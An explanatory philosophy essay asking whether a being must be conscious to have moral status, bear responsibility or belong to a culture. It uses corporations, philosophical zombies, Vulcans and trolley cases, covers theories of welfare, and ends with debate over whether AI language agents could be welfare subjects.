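# Must a being be conscious to count morally or to belong to a culture?

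## What is being asked?

Moral philosophers disagree about which things matter for their own sake. A popular answer is that only beings with experience do. On this view, humans and dogs matter and cups do not, because nothing can feel good or bad to a cup. This answer concerns what others owe to a being, but people easily stretch it to conclude that a thing without experience also cannot be responsible for anything or belong to a people with its own customs. In their survey *Consciousness and Morality*, Shepherd and Levy (2020) observe that writers on moral status and on responsibility have often assumed without argument that consciousness is necessary, and that this assumption got little scrutiny until fairly recently.

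Suppose a company promises a machinist a monthly pension for life, and a few years after he retires it stops paying, though it has the money. Most people would say the company has done wrong, and has wronged him in particular. Individual managers may have been troubled by the decision, but the company itself presumably never felt anything.

The car maker Studebaker closed its plant in South Bend, Indiana, in December 1963, and the pension plan for its hourly workers then ended without enough money to pay the benefits it had promised. According to ASPPA, an association of American pension professionals, some 4,000 workers aged between 40 and 59, with an average of 23 years of service, got about 15 cents for each dollar of promised benefit. Another 2,900, all with less than ten years' service, got nothing. People can disagree about whether Studebaker broke its word or merely ran out of money.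 But the workers' complaint made sense as a complaint against Studebaker, and it did not depend on the company having feelings.

Across the four experiments in *Corporations are Cyborgs* (2014), participants credited companies with intentions but not with feelings such as pain. They felt anger at companies cast as villains but little sympathy for companies cast as victims. Participants who had led companies themselves were more inclined to think that companies can have experiences. Shoemaker (2019) argues that corporations seem to deserve blame, yet angry blame seems unable to reach them. Such experiments record how people respond, which may not be how they should. Still, the pattern suggests that "does a company count morally?" is a badly formed question, since people treat the same company as a fit target for blame but a poor one for pity.

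### Four questions in one word

The word "count" runs together at least four things one might ask about a being or an organisation:

- Can anyone wrong it?
- Can it do wrong?
- Can it make claims as a member of a political society, for instance to a vote or a hearing?
- Can it belong to a cultural order, meaning the shared norms, roles, practices and meanings by which a group lives?

For the machinist, the answer to all four questions is yes, which is why the questions are so easy to confuse. The company is a harder case. It seems able to do wrong, although we would need to explain how an organised collective, as distinct from its members, could do so. It is much less clear whether anyone can wrong the company. An embezzler wrongs the shareholders and perhaps the pensioners, but it is not obvious that the company is also a victim.

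Political membership raises separate issues again. A contributor to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, argues that corporations would almost surely remain ineligible to vote even if everyone came to accept that they were persons, and that the law might all the same be justified in holding them morally responsible. Nor does this happen only to companies. A tourist in a foreign city can rob and suffer robbery, and has no vote there. Her neighbour at the hotel might be an emigrant who gave up his citizenship decades ago and still speaks the language, keeps the feast days and knows what to bring to a funeral. He belongs to the culture and not to the electorate. ("Culture" is itself ambiguous, because some researchers use it for any behaviour that animals learn from one another and others keep it for shared meanings.)

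Experience may still matter to each of the four, but an argument about one does not automatically apply to the others. Even if a thing that feels nothing cannot be wronged, we would need a further reason to conclude that it cannot break a promise.

### Consciousness, access and sentience

"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers adopts the usual formula that a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. The standard examples are sensations, such as the smell of coffee or the ache of a tooth, but Chalmers also includes emotions and the experience of thinking and of acting.

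Access consciousness, a term from the philosopher Ned Block, is the availability of information to a system for reasoning, report and the control of action, whether or not the system feels anything. For example, the machinist knows that his pension is due on Friday. He can tell his landlord so, work out whether it will cover the rent, and put off a purchase until it arrives. We can describe all of this completely without mentioning how anything feels to him.

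In a healthy adult, felt experience and access to information usually occur together. A toothache hurts, and the person who has it can also report it and ring the dentist. But in some cases one may occur without the other. Someone absorbed in a conversation may notice the hum of a refrigerator only when it stops. We would naturally say that she had been hearing it all along, although the information was not available to her. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain insist that they see nothing in a region of their visual field, yet guess correctly what is there. Real patients need prompting to do this, but we can imagine one who simply came to know, without prompting or any visual experience, that there was a cross on the left. That patient would have access to visual information without the ordinary felt experience of seeing.

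The distinction matters because "only conscious beings count" is a different claim depending on which kind of consciousness the speaker means. Shepherd and Levy disagree even with each other on this point. Levy has argued that a serious interest in staying alive depends on access consciousness, since a being needs information available for deliberation before it can make plans or care how its life goes. If he is right, much of what people say about the importance of consciousness may be true of access consciousness but false, or at least unproven, of experience.

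Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as the pain of a burn or the pleasure of a warm bath. It is narrower than consciousness, because a being that saw colours and followed arguments but never enjoyed or minded anything would be conscious without being sentient.

Many authors use "sentience" for consciousness in general, while others use it only for the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. Chalmers illustrates the ambiguity with a passage by Richard Ryder, the animal rights campaigner who introduced the term "sentientism" for the view that moral concern should extend to all sentient beings. In it, Ryder treats "conscious" and "sentient" as equivalent, then calls pain and pleasure the two great poles of consciousness. "Sentience" can also mean responsiveness to stimuli, with or without experience. Two authors who both write that only sentient beings matter may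 therefore disagree, without noticing, about whether a being matters if it sees colours but feels nothing good or bad.

### Patients, agents and protection for the sake of others

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* says that something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, even if only a little. A being with moral status is a moral patient. Muehlhauser's *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, written for a grant-making foundation, lists related terms such as "moral standing", "moral considerability" and "personhood", which authors only sometimes use interchangeably.

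Theories also differ over what moral status involves. For a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, having status means that your interests count toward that total. Most other theorists add that a person who disregards those interests without justification wrongs *you*, and does not just bring about a worse result. This stronger notion fits the pension case, because the machinist's complaint is about being wronged, not about a slight loss of total welfare. Many philosophers also allow degrees of status, so that a dog might matter for its own sake but less than a human does.

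A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons, have duties and be responsible for what it does. Tom Regan, the philosopher of animal rights, gives a fairly demanding definition in an extract that accompanies the *Introduction to Part One* of an anthology on animal ethics. He says moral agents can apply impartial principles to a decision and then freely choose whether to act on them. Infants cannot do this, so an infant who pokes you in the eye hurts you but does nothing wrong. Yet an adult who beats a child wrongs the child, even though the child cannot wrong anybody. So a being can be a moral patient, to whom others owe duties, without being a moral agent.

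Regan uses "moral patient" only for beings that are not moral agents. In the broader usage, an ordinary adult is both a patient and an agent. "Moral participant" is a convenient term for anything that takes part in moral relations as a patient, an agent or both.

Kant held that only moral agents are ends in themselves, as Regan notes in the National Humanities Center's *The Case for Animal Rights* (2011). Infants and animals are not moral agents, so this view has trouble explaining why we should protect them. One traditional answer is to protect them for somebody else's sake. Kant thought that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might make them cruel to humans. Someone could likewise forbid killing infants because it would cause their parents grief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral status replies that these may be good reasons, but they are not reasons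 to protect the infant for its own sake.

Protection of this sort is derivative standing, the regard given to a thing because of what it means or does for others. Wedding rings and war memorials have it, and organisations can too. During the civil rights protests, the state of Alabama demanded the membership rolls of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, and the association successfully asserted a right to keep them private. According to the INSEAD Knowledge piece, recognising such a right protects the members. The right can be recognised without supposing that the association itself would have minded the exposure.

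Two checks help to distinguish derivative standing from moral status. The first is to ask whether destroying a thing would still wrong it if nobody else had a stake in it, as when someone melts down a ring that has no owner, heirs or admirers. The second is to avoid inferring status from the size of a duty. A parent has a special obligation not to harm her own child, on top of the reason any stranger has, but it does not follow that her child has a higher status than the child next door. Similarly, the company's promise gives the machinist a claim on this company that he has on no other, in addition to whatever he is owed as a person. One therefore cannot infer a thing's moral status from the rights it holds or from how bad it would be to destroy it.

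### "If" and "only if"

A condition is sufficient for something if meeting it is enough, and necessary if the thing is impossible without it. Being a dog is sufficient for being an animal but not necessary, since cats are animals too.

Most people grant that the capacity to suffer is sufficient for moral status. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* describes theories on which an animal's sentience is reason enough not to harm it directly, even though human interests take priority when the two conflict. Kant would not accept that suffering without rational agency gives a being any claim of its own. But the livelier dispute, and the one that matters for companies and traditions, is over whether a being can count *without* the capacity to suffer, or without any experience at all.

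Even if consciousness is sufficient for moral status, it may not be necessary. If a dog matters because it can suffer, it doesn't follow that only things that can suffer matter. A river cannot suffer, but it might matter for another reason. Muehlhauser found several other possible grounds for moral status in the academic literature, including rational agency, self-awareness, desires about the future and the ability to take part in reciprocal relationships. He notes that some philosophers have considered ecosystems and companies as possible moral patients. But he writes that if a fish is not conscious, he is not sure he cares whether its preferences are satisfied, any more than he cares whether a chess computer wins its matches.

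To refute the claim that experience is sufficient for mattering morally, one needs a being that can suffer but does not matter. To refute the claim that experience is necessary, one needs a being that feels nothing but matters for its own sake, not merely to others. Important things that lack experience, such as flags or cathedrals, are therefore counterexamples only if they would still matter with no one left to care about them. Necessity also has to be tested separately for each role, because experience could be necessary for having moral status but not for having duties or holding a place in a ritual.

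### The zombie as a device

Companies are a poor test of whether a being must be conscious to count morally, because they differ from people in too many other ways. A company has no face or childhood, and its owners can split it in two and sell the halves. If it seems that nobody can wrong a company, that might be because it isn't conscious or because of any of these other differences.

Philosophers avoid this problem by imagining philosophical zombies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* defines them as exactly like us in every physical respect but without conscious experience, so there is nothing it is like to be one. They behave as we do. They say "ow" when they burn themselves, and some of them discuss consciousness. If we owe different things to a person and her zombie twin, the difference must come from experience or from something that depends on it. Some philosophers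 think, for example, that a being without consciousness could not genuinely want or believe anything. The same comparison works for the other roles. We can ask whether a zombie employer that stopped the machinist's pension would deserve blame, or whether a zombie neighbour who knew all the songs would belong at the feast.

Few philosophers, if any, think that zombies exist, and many think that they could not. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey in which 16.4% of respondents accepted or leaned toward the view that zombies are inconceivable, 36.5% that they are conceivable but not possible, and 24.4% that they are possible. This disagreement matters in the philosophy of mind because, if an exact physical duplicate without experience were possible, that would show that the mind is not wholly physical.

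The moral use of the idea requires much less. One can ask what would follow if experience were missing and everything else remained, just as a physics teacher can ask how a ball would roll on a frictionless surface. Chalmers therefore leaves the definition open. Someone who thinks a physical duplicate without consciousness makes no sense can substitute a being that merely behaves as humans do, or a non-conscious system as close to an ordinary human as possible. These looser versions also differ from humans in other ways, so a verdict about them is correspondingly weaker evidence about experience.

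People may also imagine a zombie incorrectly. Daniel Dennett, a leading critic of the idea, complained that people who claim to conceive of zombies underestimate the task and end up picturing something that violates their own definition. He was writing about the philosophy of mind, but the complaint also applies in ethics. Anyone who pictures the zombie as a little wooden, or slow to laugh, is no longer comparing two beings that differ only in experience.

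## Why do many philosophers hold that only conscious beings matter for their own sake?

People thought that suffering gave animals a claim on humans long before anyone had a theory about it. Mazor and colleagues (2022) point to the Indian principle of nonviolence, which its followers extended to animals because animals can suffer and want things, and to the Pythagoreans of ancient Greece. Followers of Aristotle, who dominated medieval philosophy, however, took animals' limited ability to reason as a sign that animals had no minds, and concluded that they had no moral status.

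Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, wrote in 1789 that the question to ask about animals was "Can they suffer?", not whether they could reason or talk. His question became the slogan of the modern view. Bentham was arguing that animals count morally, and his argument left open whether things that cannot suffer might matter too.

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer excluded beings that cannot suffer or enjoy things. He wrote that this capacity is "a prerequisite for having interests at all", and he took moral consideration to mean giving weight to a being's interests, so a being without the capacity has nothing to weigh. Singer had little reason to dwell on this exclusion, because he was arguing against people who excluded too many beings. In the preface, quoted in Nautilus' *The Moral Importance of Understanding Consciousness* (2017),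 he said that he was writing for people who wanted to end oppression and exploitation wherever they occur, not for "animal lovers".

Ryder coined "sentientism" as a name for a more inclusive successor to humanism. He said he could equally have called it "consciousism", but he disliked that word even more. In *Boundaries of Consideration*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) separates two views called sentientism. On the consciousness version, a being has interests worth considering if and only if it can have some kind of felt experience. On the affective version, its experience must also include pleasure and pain. Bentham's and Singer's views fit the affective version. Both versions exclude zombies, and most philosophers still accept some form of this exclusion. Levy (2024) argues against it in *Consciousness Ain’t All That*, but grants that most philosophers think phenomenal consciousness underlies moral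 considerability or at least contributes a lot to it.

### What the usual arguments support

Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, lists three ways to justify the view, using "sentience" for consciousness in general.

One reason is introspection. When you burn your hand, the pain immediately strikes you as bad, without any moral theory. It seems bad because of how it feels, so the same feeling should be bad when somebody else has it. There are exceptions, such as masochists and people with pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which patients feel pain but do not mind it. Some philosophers also doubt that introspection is reliable about such things. Even if it is, you might learn from attending to a pain only that pain matters. You could not learn that nothing matters in a being without pain, because you have never introspected the absence of all experience. So introspection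 supports at most the claim that consciousness is sufficient for mattering, not the claim that it is necessary.

Another argument starts from the link between feeling and interests. Dung argues that frustrating someone's interests without a good reason wrongs them, so having interests is enough for moral status. A being in pain has an interest in the pain stopping, so some experiences are enough for moral status. This is again an argument that feeling is sufficient, and it shows that feeling is necessary only if we add Singer's premise that a being without feelings has no interests. Dung's reasoning does not support that premise, and anyone who thinks that unfelt desires could make a being's life go better or worse will reject it.

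Dung also supports the view by comparing pairs of cases that are alike except for experience. Surgery on an anaesthetised patient is less bad than the same surgery on a patient who feels it, even if the wound and the recovery are identical. The unhappiness of a patient with locked-in syndrome, who is awake but cannot move, is bad in itself, and there is no similar worry about a patient in a coma. If experience is the only difference within each pair, it must account for the moral difference.

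These comparisons show that experience matters morally, but not that it is all that matters. A surgeon who takes a healthy kidney from an anaesthetised patient without her consent wrongs her seriously, although she feels nothing during the operation. A defender of the view can reply that she still has the *capacity* for experience and will wake up to a life with one kidney. That is a good reply, but it means that the anaesthesia cases compare different episodes in the lives of conscious beings. To support the claim that consciousness is necessary, we would need to compare a conscious being with one that could never feel anything, and then judge that the second has no claim on us at all.

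Dung defends only what he calls weak sentientism, the view that consciousness is relevant to moral status or value in some cases, and leaves open whether other properties are relevant too. He reports that ethicists accept this claim almost unanimously, but that is not evidence that they agree that *only* conscious beings matter.

### Zombies on the tracks

Chalmers makes the comparison directly. You choose which of two tracks a runaway trolley takes, and it will kill whoever is on that track. You have to ignore any good the zombies might do for others.

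In one version of the trolley problem, a conscious human is on one track and a zombie, which behaves like a human but isn't conscious, is on the other. Chalmers has a strong judgement that you should save the human. Someone who thinks it makes no difference which one you save must believe that consciousness adds no moral value to what the two share, such as their behaviour and perhaps their intelligence.

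Now put five zombies on the second track. Chalmers still thinks you should save the human, though he is less confident. If he is right, the zombies matter much less than humans do. This verdict goes further than the one-to-one verdict, which would be consistent with a zombie mattering nearly as much as a human and losing only a close contest. (It does assume that five lives count for more than one. People who reject such adding up will learn less from the case.)

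Neither verdict shows that zombies don't matter at all. To test that claim, Chalmers puts one conscious chicken on one track and a planet of humanoid zombies on the other. If zombies have no moral status, you should save the chicken. People disagree widely about this case, and Chalmers describes his own intuitions as quite unclear, though in practice he would kill the chicken.

One reason is moral uncertainty. Suppose you are 99.9% sure that zombies don't matter, but think there is a 0.1% chance that each matters as much as a chicken. The expected loss from killing a zombie is then a thousandth of a chicken. If ten zombies are on one track and a chicken is on the other, the expected loss from killing the zombies is a hundredth of a chicken, so you should save the chicken. With a thousand zombies, the expected losses are equal. With eight billion, about the number of people on Earth, the expected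 loss is eight million chickens. In general, if *p* is the probability that each zombie matters as much as a chicken and *N* is the number of zombies, you should save the zombies whenever *p* × *N* is greater than one.

The same arithmetic applies to the choice between one human and five zombies. If each zombie has a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering as much as a human, the five together have an expected weight of 0.005 humans, and you should save the human. You should still save the human if you put the chance at 15%, because the expected weight is then only 0.75. So someone who saves the human might take seriously the idea that zombies matter fully, while someone who saves the planet might be almost certain that they don't matter at all. People's choices in these cases are therefore a rather poor guide to their beliefs about moral status.

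Pushing the calculation this far is also suspicious. Anyone who gives teapots even a tiny chance of mattering would, by the same calculation, have to save a large enough pile of them over a chicken. People who refuse to save the teapots may also have to reject this argument for saving the zombies, or else explain why the chance is zero for teapots but not for zombies.

Chalmers's explanation is that zombies can arguably have intelligence, rationality and agency, which might give a being some moral status without consciousness. He adds that many people think a tree or a forest matters in its own right to some degree, and if a tree can, presumably a zombie can too. He therefore thinks the case that consciousness matters a great deal is strong, but the case that it is required is somewhat weaker. He thinks it would not be unreasonable to hold that a zombie has partial, or perhaps even full,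 moral status. This is much more guarded than the claim that only conscious beings count, and the caution seems right, because the only trolley case that tests that claim is the one where he has no clear intuition.

### Does the experience have to feel good or bad?

Singer's criterion requires more than consciousness, because a being must also be able to suffer or enjoy things. Chalmers finds the view that only beings capable of such feelings matter morally "near-obviously false". His main argument concerns philosophical Vulcans, who are conscious but feel no pleasure or pain.

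A philosophical Vulcan perceives, thinks and acts consciously, but never feels pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. Mr Spock of *Star Trek* inspired the name, but he isn't a Vulcan in this sense because he has some emotions, which he keeps under control. As far as Chalmers knows, no real person is one either. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who cannot feel pain and has little or no experience of fear or sadness, comes close to having no bad experiences, but she has plenty of good ones. A philosophical Vulcan might still want to advance science or help the people around it, because it judges these things to be important.

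Chalmers would not choose to become a Vulcan, but he thinks a Vulcan's life matters about as much as a human's. He thinks it would be wrong to kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human, and monstrous to kill even one to avoid an hour's drive.

To support this intuition, Chalmers considers conscious humans whose feelings are extremely faint. Suppose a woman's greatest joys and worst agonies have a hundredth of the usual strength. If she matters as much as anyone else, it seems strange that removing the last hundredth should make her not matter at all. If she matters only a hundredth as much, then real people with a narrow emotional range seem to matter less than people with a wider one, a conclusion Chalmers also calls monstrous.

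It's hard to disagree with Chalmers about the neighbours, but the other half of his argument is less convincing. A defender of the affective version can say that any capacity for feeling is enough to make a being matter, and that having more of it makes no difference. Moral status would then drop sharply where that capacity reaches zero, as we should expect if feeling is a necessary condition. Chalmers's own view may imply a similar drop. If experience in general can become gradually fainter, we could ask why the faintest experience should separate a being that matters from a zombie that doesn't.

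Smithies defends the affective version in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*. He thinks people who pity the Vulcan have often failed to imagine one. They may remove its bodily pains and pleasures but leave it able to be pleased about things, as a motorcyclist numbed by anaesthetic can be glad to have survived a crash. Or they may leave it with felt desires and emotions, which Smithies takes to be pleasant or unpleasant by nature. A real Vulcan would not be glad that its experiment had worked or sorry that its friend had died.

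Smithies also argues that the trolley cases blur the difference between moral status and moral significance. It would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great painting to shorten your commute, but he thinks this is because of their significance to beings with welfare. Killing a Vulcan might also be wrong only for that kind of reason, and the reluctance to blow up a planet of zombies might have the same explanation.

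Chalmers replies that killing the Vulcan still seems about as bad as killing a human, even if we stipulate that its death will affect nobody else. It may be hard to fully accept that stipulation, but how bad the killing seems supports his view, since few people think that burning a painting is as bad as murder.

Smithies then considers a simpler case than the Vulcans. In its most basic version, which Chalmers describes, a blob on the ocean floor has only occasional experiences of brightness. The Blob in Smithies's paper can also think "That is red" when it sees something red, but it does not care whether red things are there or whether it goes on existing. Smithies asks what could make its life go better or worse. Moving red objects closer would not benefit it, and he thinks that even destroying it would not harm it. He himself has no preference between a permanent coma and lying forever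 with one tune going round in his head.

In *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status*, DeGrazia (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about an imaginary robot that consciously perceives, thinks and remembers but doesn't mind the prospect of its own destruction. He suggests that we might admire it as we admire an oak or a rainbow, but we could not sympathise with it.

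The light-sensing blob troubles Chalmers. He is somewhat inclined to give it partial moral status, but is open to being wrong. He is much more confident about any creature that can consciously think, so he would rather require any one of conscious thought, agency or feeling than require feeling specifically.

### Radioman and the Vulcan's reasons

The obvious difference between a Vulcan and a blob is that the Vulcan has goals. Smithies argues that these goals don't make the Vulcan matter for its own sake, using Radioman, a character he borrows from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman is disposed to turn on any radio that he sees is off. He doesn't want music or news, and he gets no pleasure from turning radios on. Smithies, following Quinn, thinks that this disposition gives Radioman no reason to turn on radios, and that turning them on does him no good.

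The full argument has two premises:

1. A being has welfare only if it has desires or similar attitudes that give it justifying reasons to act.
2. Such attitudes give it reasons only by disposing it to feel pleasure in what it wants.

It follows that a being with no capacity for pleasure has no welfare. Smithies also assumes that all and only beings with welfare have moral status, so neither Vulcans nor zombies have moral status. The first premise develops Peter Railton's idea that what is good for someone must be able to engage them in some way. Without this requirement, we could say that being conscious is good for the Blob, even though the Blob is completely indifferent to it.

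Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Chalmers points out that a Vulcan scientist is not much like Radioman, because she believes that her research is important and acts for that reason. Smithies answers that justification cannot start with a belief about value. If the scientist has no grounds for her belief, it justifies nothing, and if she has grounds, then those grounds provide the justification. Chalmers responds that one could make the same argument about mathematical beliefs, yet few people conclude that their justification must come from pleasure.

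Radioman takes no pleasure in turning on radios and sees no point in it. Quinn himself thought the missing element was a belief that the action leads to something good. Smithies objects that children and animals act reasonably on their desires without any such belief. This objection may show that evaluative beliefs are not the *only* source of reasons, but the second premise requires that they are never a source, and the Radioman example doesn't establish that.

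The philosopher Luke Roelofs has proposed a compromise, which Chalmers and Smithies both discuss. On his motivational version of sentientism, consciousness matters morally when it can motivate a being to act, either through feelings or through something else, such as a conscious judgement that a goal is worthwhile. Roelofs leaves open which kinds of experience can do this. The Vulcan scientist therefore counts if motivation without feeling is possible, and the blob doesn't.

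| | Zombie | Light-sensing blob | Vulcan with goals | Human with faint feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective version | No | No | No | Yes |
| Motivational version | No | No | Yes, if it can have motivation without feeling | Yes |
| Consciousness version | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Chalmers finds Roelofs's version much more tenable than the affective one, but worries that it is still too strict. He imagines a pure thinker, who has rich conscious thoughts about mathematics and philosophy but no senses, no feelings and no motivation to act. He thinks killing such a being would be a very serious wrong. He may be right, but the example is hard to judge, because a mind that pursues a proof step by step seems to want something. Chalmers acknowledges this, and is not sure that a thinker with no motivation even to think is possible.

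### Why would experience be required?

Every answer in the table's zombie column is "no", and so far the support for those answers has been mostly intuition. Chalmers sketches an explanation on which a being has moral status if and only if things can go well or badly for it, and things can go well or badly for it if and only if it is conscious.

Hedonists can easily explain why welfare would require consciousness, because they think only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse, and both are conscious experiences. But Chalmers rejects hedonism, partly because two people with the same experiences can differ in welfare if one of them is deceived about her whole life. If knowledge, friendship or getting what you want can also be good for you, the hedonists' explanation is not enough, since it is not obvious why a zombie could not have some of these goods.

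Chalmers suggests, in what he calls a speculative proposal, that consciousness makes the other goods possible. In his view, things are "genuinely meaningful and so genuinely valuable" only to a conscious being. He adds an optional claim that experience directly acquaints a being with at least some part of reality, and that without this acquaintance nothing could mean anything to it.

Whether this is an argument depends on what "meaningful to" means. A job might be meaningful to someone if she organises her life around it, defends it when others belittle it and looks for another when she loses it. A zombie could do all of that, so on this reading Chalmers's claim that nothing is meaningful to a zombie appears to be false. Alternatively, things might be meaningful to a being only if they figure in its experience. The claim is then trivially true, but we still need a reason to think that things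 can be good or bad for a being only if they figure in its experience, and someone who wasn't already convinced that zombies lack welfare would have no reason to accept that. The appeal to acquaintance doesn't supply a reason either.

Smithies made a similar complaint about the version in Chalmers's earlier book *Reality+* (2022), which called consciousness the ground of all value. According to Smithies, merely asserting this about welfare endorses the view without explaining it. He also warns against inferring that consciousness is good *for* the conscious being from the claim that consciousness is good. If a universe contained only one creature, which felt nothing but pain, it might be wonderful that consciousness existed at all, but the creature would still be better off without it. Levy thinks many accounts that base moral considerability on consciousness similarly beg the question.

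Smithies's own explanation does better in this respect because it starts from a claim about reasons for action that someone could accept before forming any opinion about zombies. But that claim excludes zombies only when combined with his disputed premise about pleasure, and the resulting argument also excludes Vulcans. Chalmers includes Vulcans but offers less of an explanation. For now, a philosopher who wants to exclude zombies and include Vulcans seems to be relying mainly on the intuition that this is the right place to draw the line.

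### Do other people share the intuition?

Since the case relies so heavily on intuition, it matters whether people outside philosophy share that intuition. Jaeger and Bosten (2026), in *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing Across Six Diverse Cultures*, studied 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In every country, the moral standing people gave an entity was most strongly related to how far they thought it could feel pleasure and pain. This fits Bentham's question well, but other factors may also influence people's judgements, and a correlation cannot show that they treat feeling as a requirement for moral standing.

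In *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, Mazor, Risoli and colleagues used a choice closer to the trolley cases. They ran three experiments with 652 English-speaking adults. In the first, 50 participants read about eight pairs of imaginary alien species. One species in each pair had more of some feature, such as finer vision or the ability to recognise itself in a mirror. A fire had trapped a group of each species, and the participant could save only one group.

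The group with more of the feature always had ten members. The other group also started at ten, then gained a member for the next participant whenever someone let it die and lost one whenever someone saved it. After ten participants, the other group's size averaged across five such chains was 14.4 for richer visual perception, 13.6 for biological similarity to humans and 12.0 for more complex good and bad feelings. The average for self-awareness was only 11.6, although self-awareness raised participants' ratings of how conscious the aliens were more than any other feature did. The chains were too short to treat these figures as exchange rates between lives.

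Sharper eyesight did at least as well as a richer emotional life, but this result offers only limited support to a defender of Vulcans. Both species in the emotional pair had good and bad moods, and the researchers described no species as lacking feelings altogether. The participants were comparing beings with more and less of a capacity, rather than a human with a zombie.

In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) concluded from a series of experiments that lay people judge moral standing by two independent cues: the capacity to feel pain and pleasure, and agency, by which they mean the complexity of a being's thinking and way of life. If the cues are independent, people should give more standing to a being with a complex life than to one with a simple life, even when neither can feel anything. That would make the unease about destroying a planet of zombies an ordinary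 reaction, since zombies feel nothing but have as much agency as humans.

Sytsma and Machery also suggest that philosophy's two main traditions about moral standing, one based on feeling and the other on agency, reflect these same two cues. If so, a philosopher who consults her intuitions about zombies may be giving more weight to one common-sense cue than to the other, and her confidence that only feeling counts is weaker evidence than she thinks.

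## Can anything be good or bad for a being that feels nothing?

Singer excluded beings without feelings from moral concern because he thought they had no interests, so his argument depends on a claim about welfare. A welfare subject is a being for which things can go well or badly. Most participants in the debate accept that any welfare subject is at least a candidate for moral status, since others could do something for its sake. They disagree about whether a being that feels nothing can be a welfare subject.

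In 1993 Singer held both that only beings with feelings have welfare and that your life goes well when you get what you want. Mogensen points out in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* (2024) that these views are in tension, because it is far from obvious that you must be conscious to get what you want. Singer has since become a hedonist, which removes the tension.

A hypothetical zombie scientist has worked for twenty years on a vaccine against a cattle disease, turning down better-paid jobs and quarrelling with her critics. In one version of her life the vaccine works, and in another a rival burns her notes and she never finishes. Is the first life better for her, even though she feels nothing in either?

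### What the theories of welfare imply

Hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain, is the only one of the three main theories of well-being that immediately excludes the scientist. If pleasure is a feeling, she has never had any, so neither life is better for her than the other.

Whether hedonism rules out welfare for a being that feels nothing depends on what pleasure is. Some philosophers explain pleasure by attitudes. On their view, a hot bath is pleasant because the bather wants the sensation to continue. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, suggest that a being with no sensations might still be pleased *that* something had happened, which would be enough for welfare on some versions of hedonism. Many philosophers also reject hedonism because of the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you any experiences you liked while you achieved nothing. If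 you would be worse off inside it, a good life depends on more than how it feels.

On the desire theory, your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. The scientist wants a working vaccine, and she gets one only in the first life. On the standard account, a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce behaviour that would bring about the thing desired. Feeling is not part of this definition. Mogensen, for example, wants to finish a series of novels, and presumably still wants to during weeks when he never thinks about it. A minority of philosophers disagree, and some of them hold that to want something is just to be disposed to take pleasure in it, in which case a zombie wants nothing.

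The philosopher Charles Siewert has a different worry. He wants, among other things, to feel the sun on his cheeks, so a zombie twin with the same desires could never satisfy them all. Levy replies that people also have desires they will never satisfy, such as his own to play football for Arsenal. This is a good reply, because if the twin's frustration is bad for it, then it is a welfare subject after all.

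The third theory is a list of things that are good for people, usually including knowledge, achievement and friendship. Friendship may require felt warmth, but inventing a vaccine that works is an achievement whatever the inventor feels. The philosopher Eden Lin has proposed that knowledge benefits its owner only if it is of a special kind that involves consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call this ad hoc, and it does look designed to exclude zombies.

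### An argument against requiring consciousness

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were writing about "language agents", AI systems that combine a language model with stored records of their observations and goals. One such agent in a simulated village had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, so it invited the residents and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think there are good reasons to credit such agents with welfare, whether or not they are conscious. A reply, *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025), disputes that the leading versions of the three theories imply this. The zombie scientist is a clearer test because she lacks only experience and whatever depends on it.

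Applied to her, the argument has three premises:

1. Some of the things that make a life better do not consist in experiences.
2. A being without consciousness can have some of these things.
3. Any being that can have something that makes a life better is a welfare subject.

It follows that a being without consciousness can be a welfare subject. Anyone persuaded by the experience machine thought experiment has a reason to accept the first premise, and the standard accounts of desire and knowledge support the second. The third is half of a principle that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call Simple Connection.

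Lin gives a reason to think that a being that feels nothing can still have welfare. If two people with the same experiences can differ in welfare, as when one of them is deceived, then welfare may not require feeling.

One answer is that a being might have to be conscious for anything to be good or bad for it, even if consciousness isn't what makes its life better. Similarly, candidates for election in many countries must be citizens, but citizenship doesn't win them votes.

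Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer two cases against this answer. In the first, the zombie gains a single unchanging experience of plain white. She is now conscious, but it is hard to believe that her vaccine benefits her today if it didn't yesterday. They think the same is true if the experience is a constant faint pleasure unconnected to anything she does. In the second, someone's life improves during a dreamless sleep, as when a novelist's book wins a prize overnight. The rule therefore can't require a being to be conscious at the time. It could require only the *capacity* for consciousness, but then a being that never had an experience could still be eligible, which seems to remove the rule's appeal.

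In his 2026 reply, *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit grants the first two premises for the sake of argument but rejects the third. He agrees that the white field makes no difference, because he thinks a welfare subject must be able to feel good or bad. He says the constant pleasure does create a welfare subject, but one with no connection to the zombie's desires. If she instead felt satisfaction when her vaccine worked, we would judge that the success had benefited her.

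That judgement seems right, but it is awkward for Veit. If success benefits her only when it is suitably connected to her feelings, then consciousness looks like part of what makes success good for her, rather than a separate rule about eligibility. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini drew this conclusion from the case. Veit can answer that the connection may be loose. He suggests that only desires a person has consciously experienced at least once matter to her welfare. The novelist's prize would then benefit her while she slept, but satisfying a drive she could never become aware of would not.

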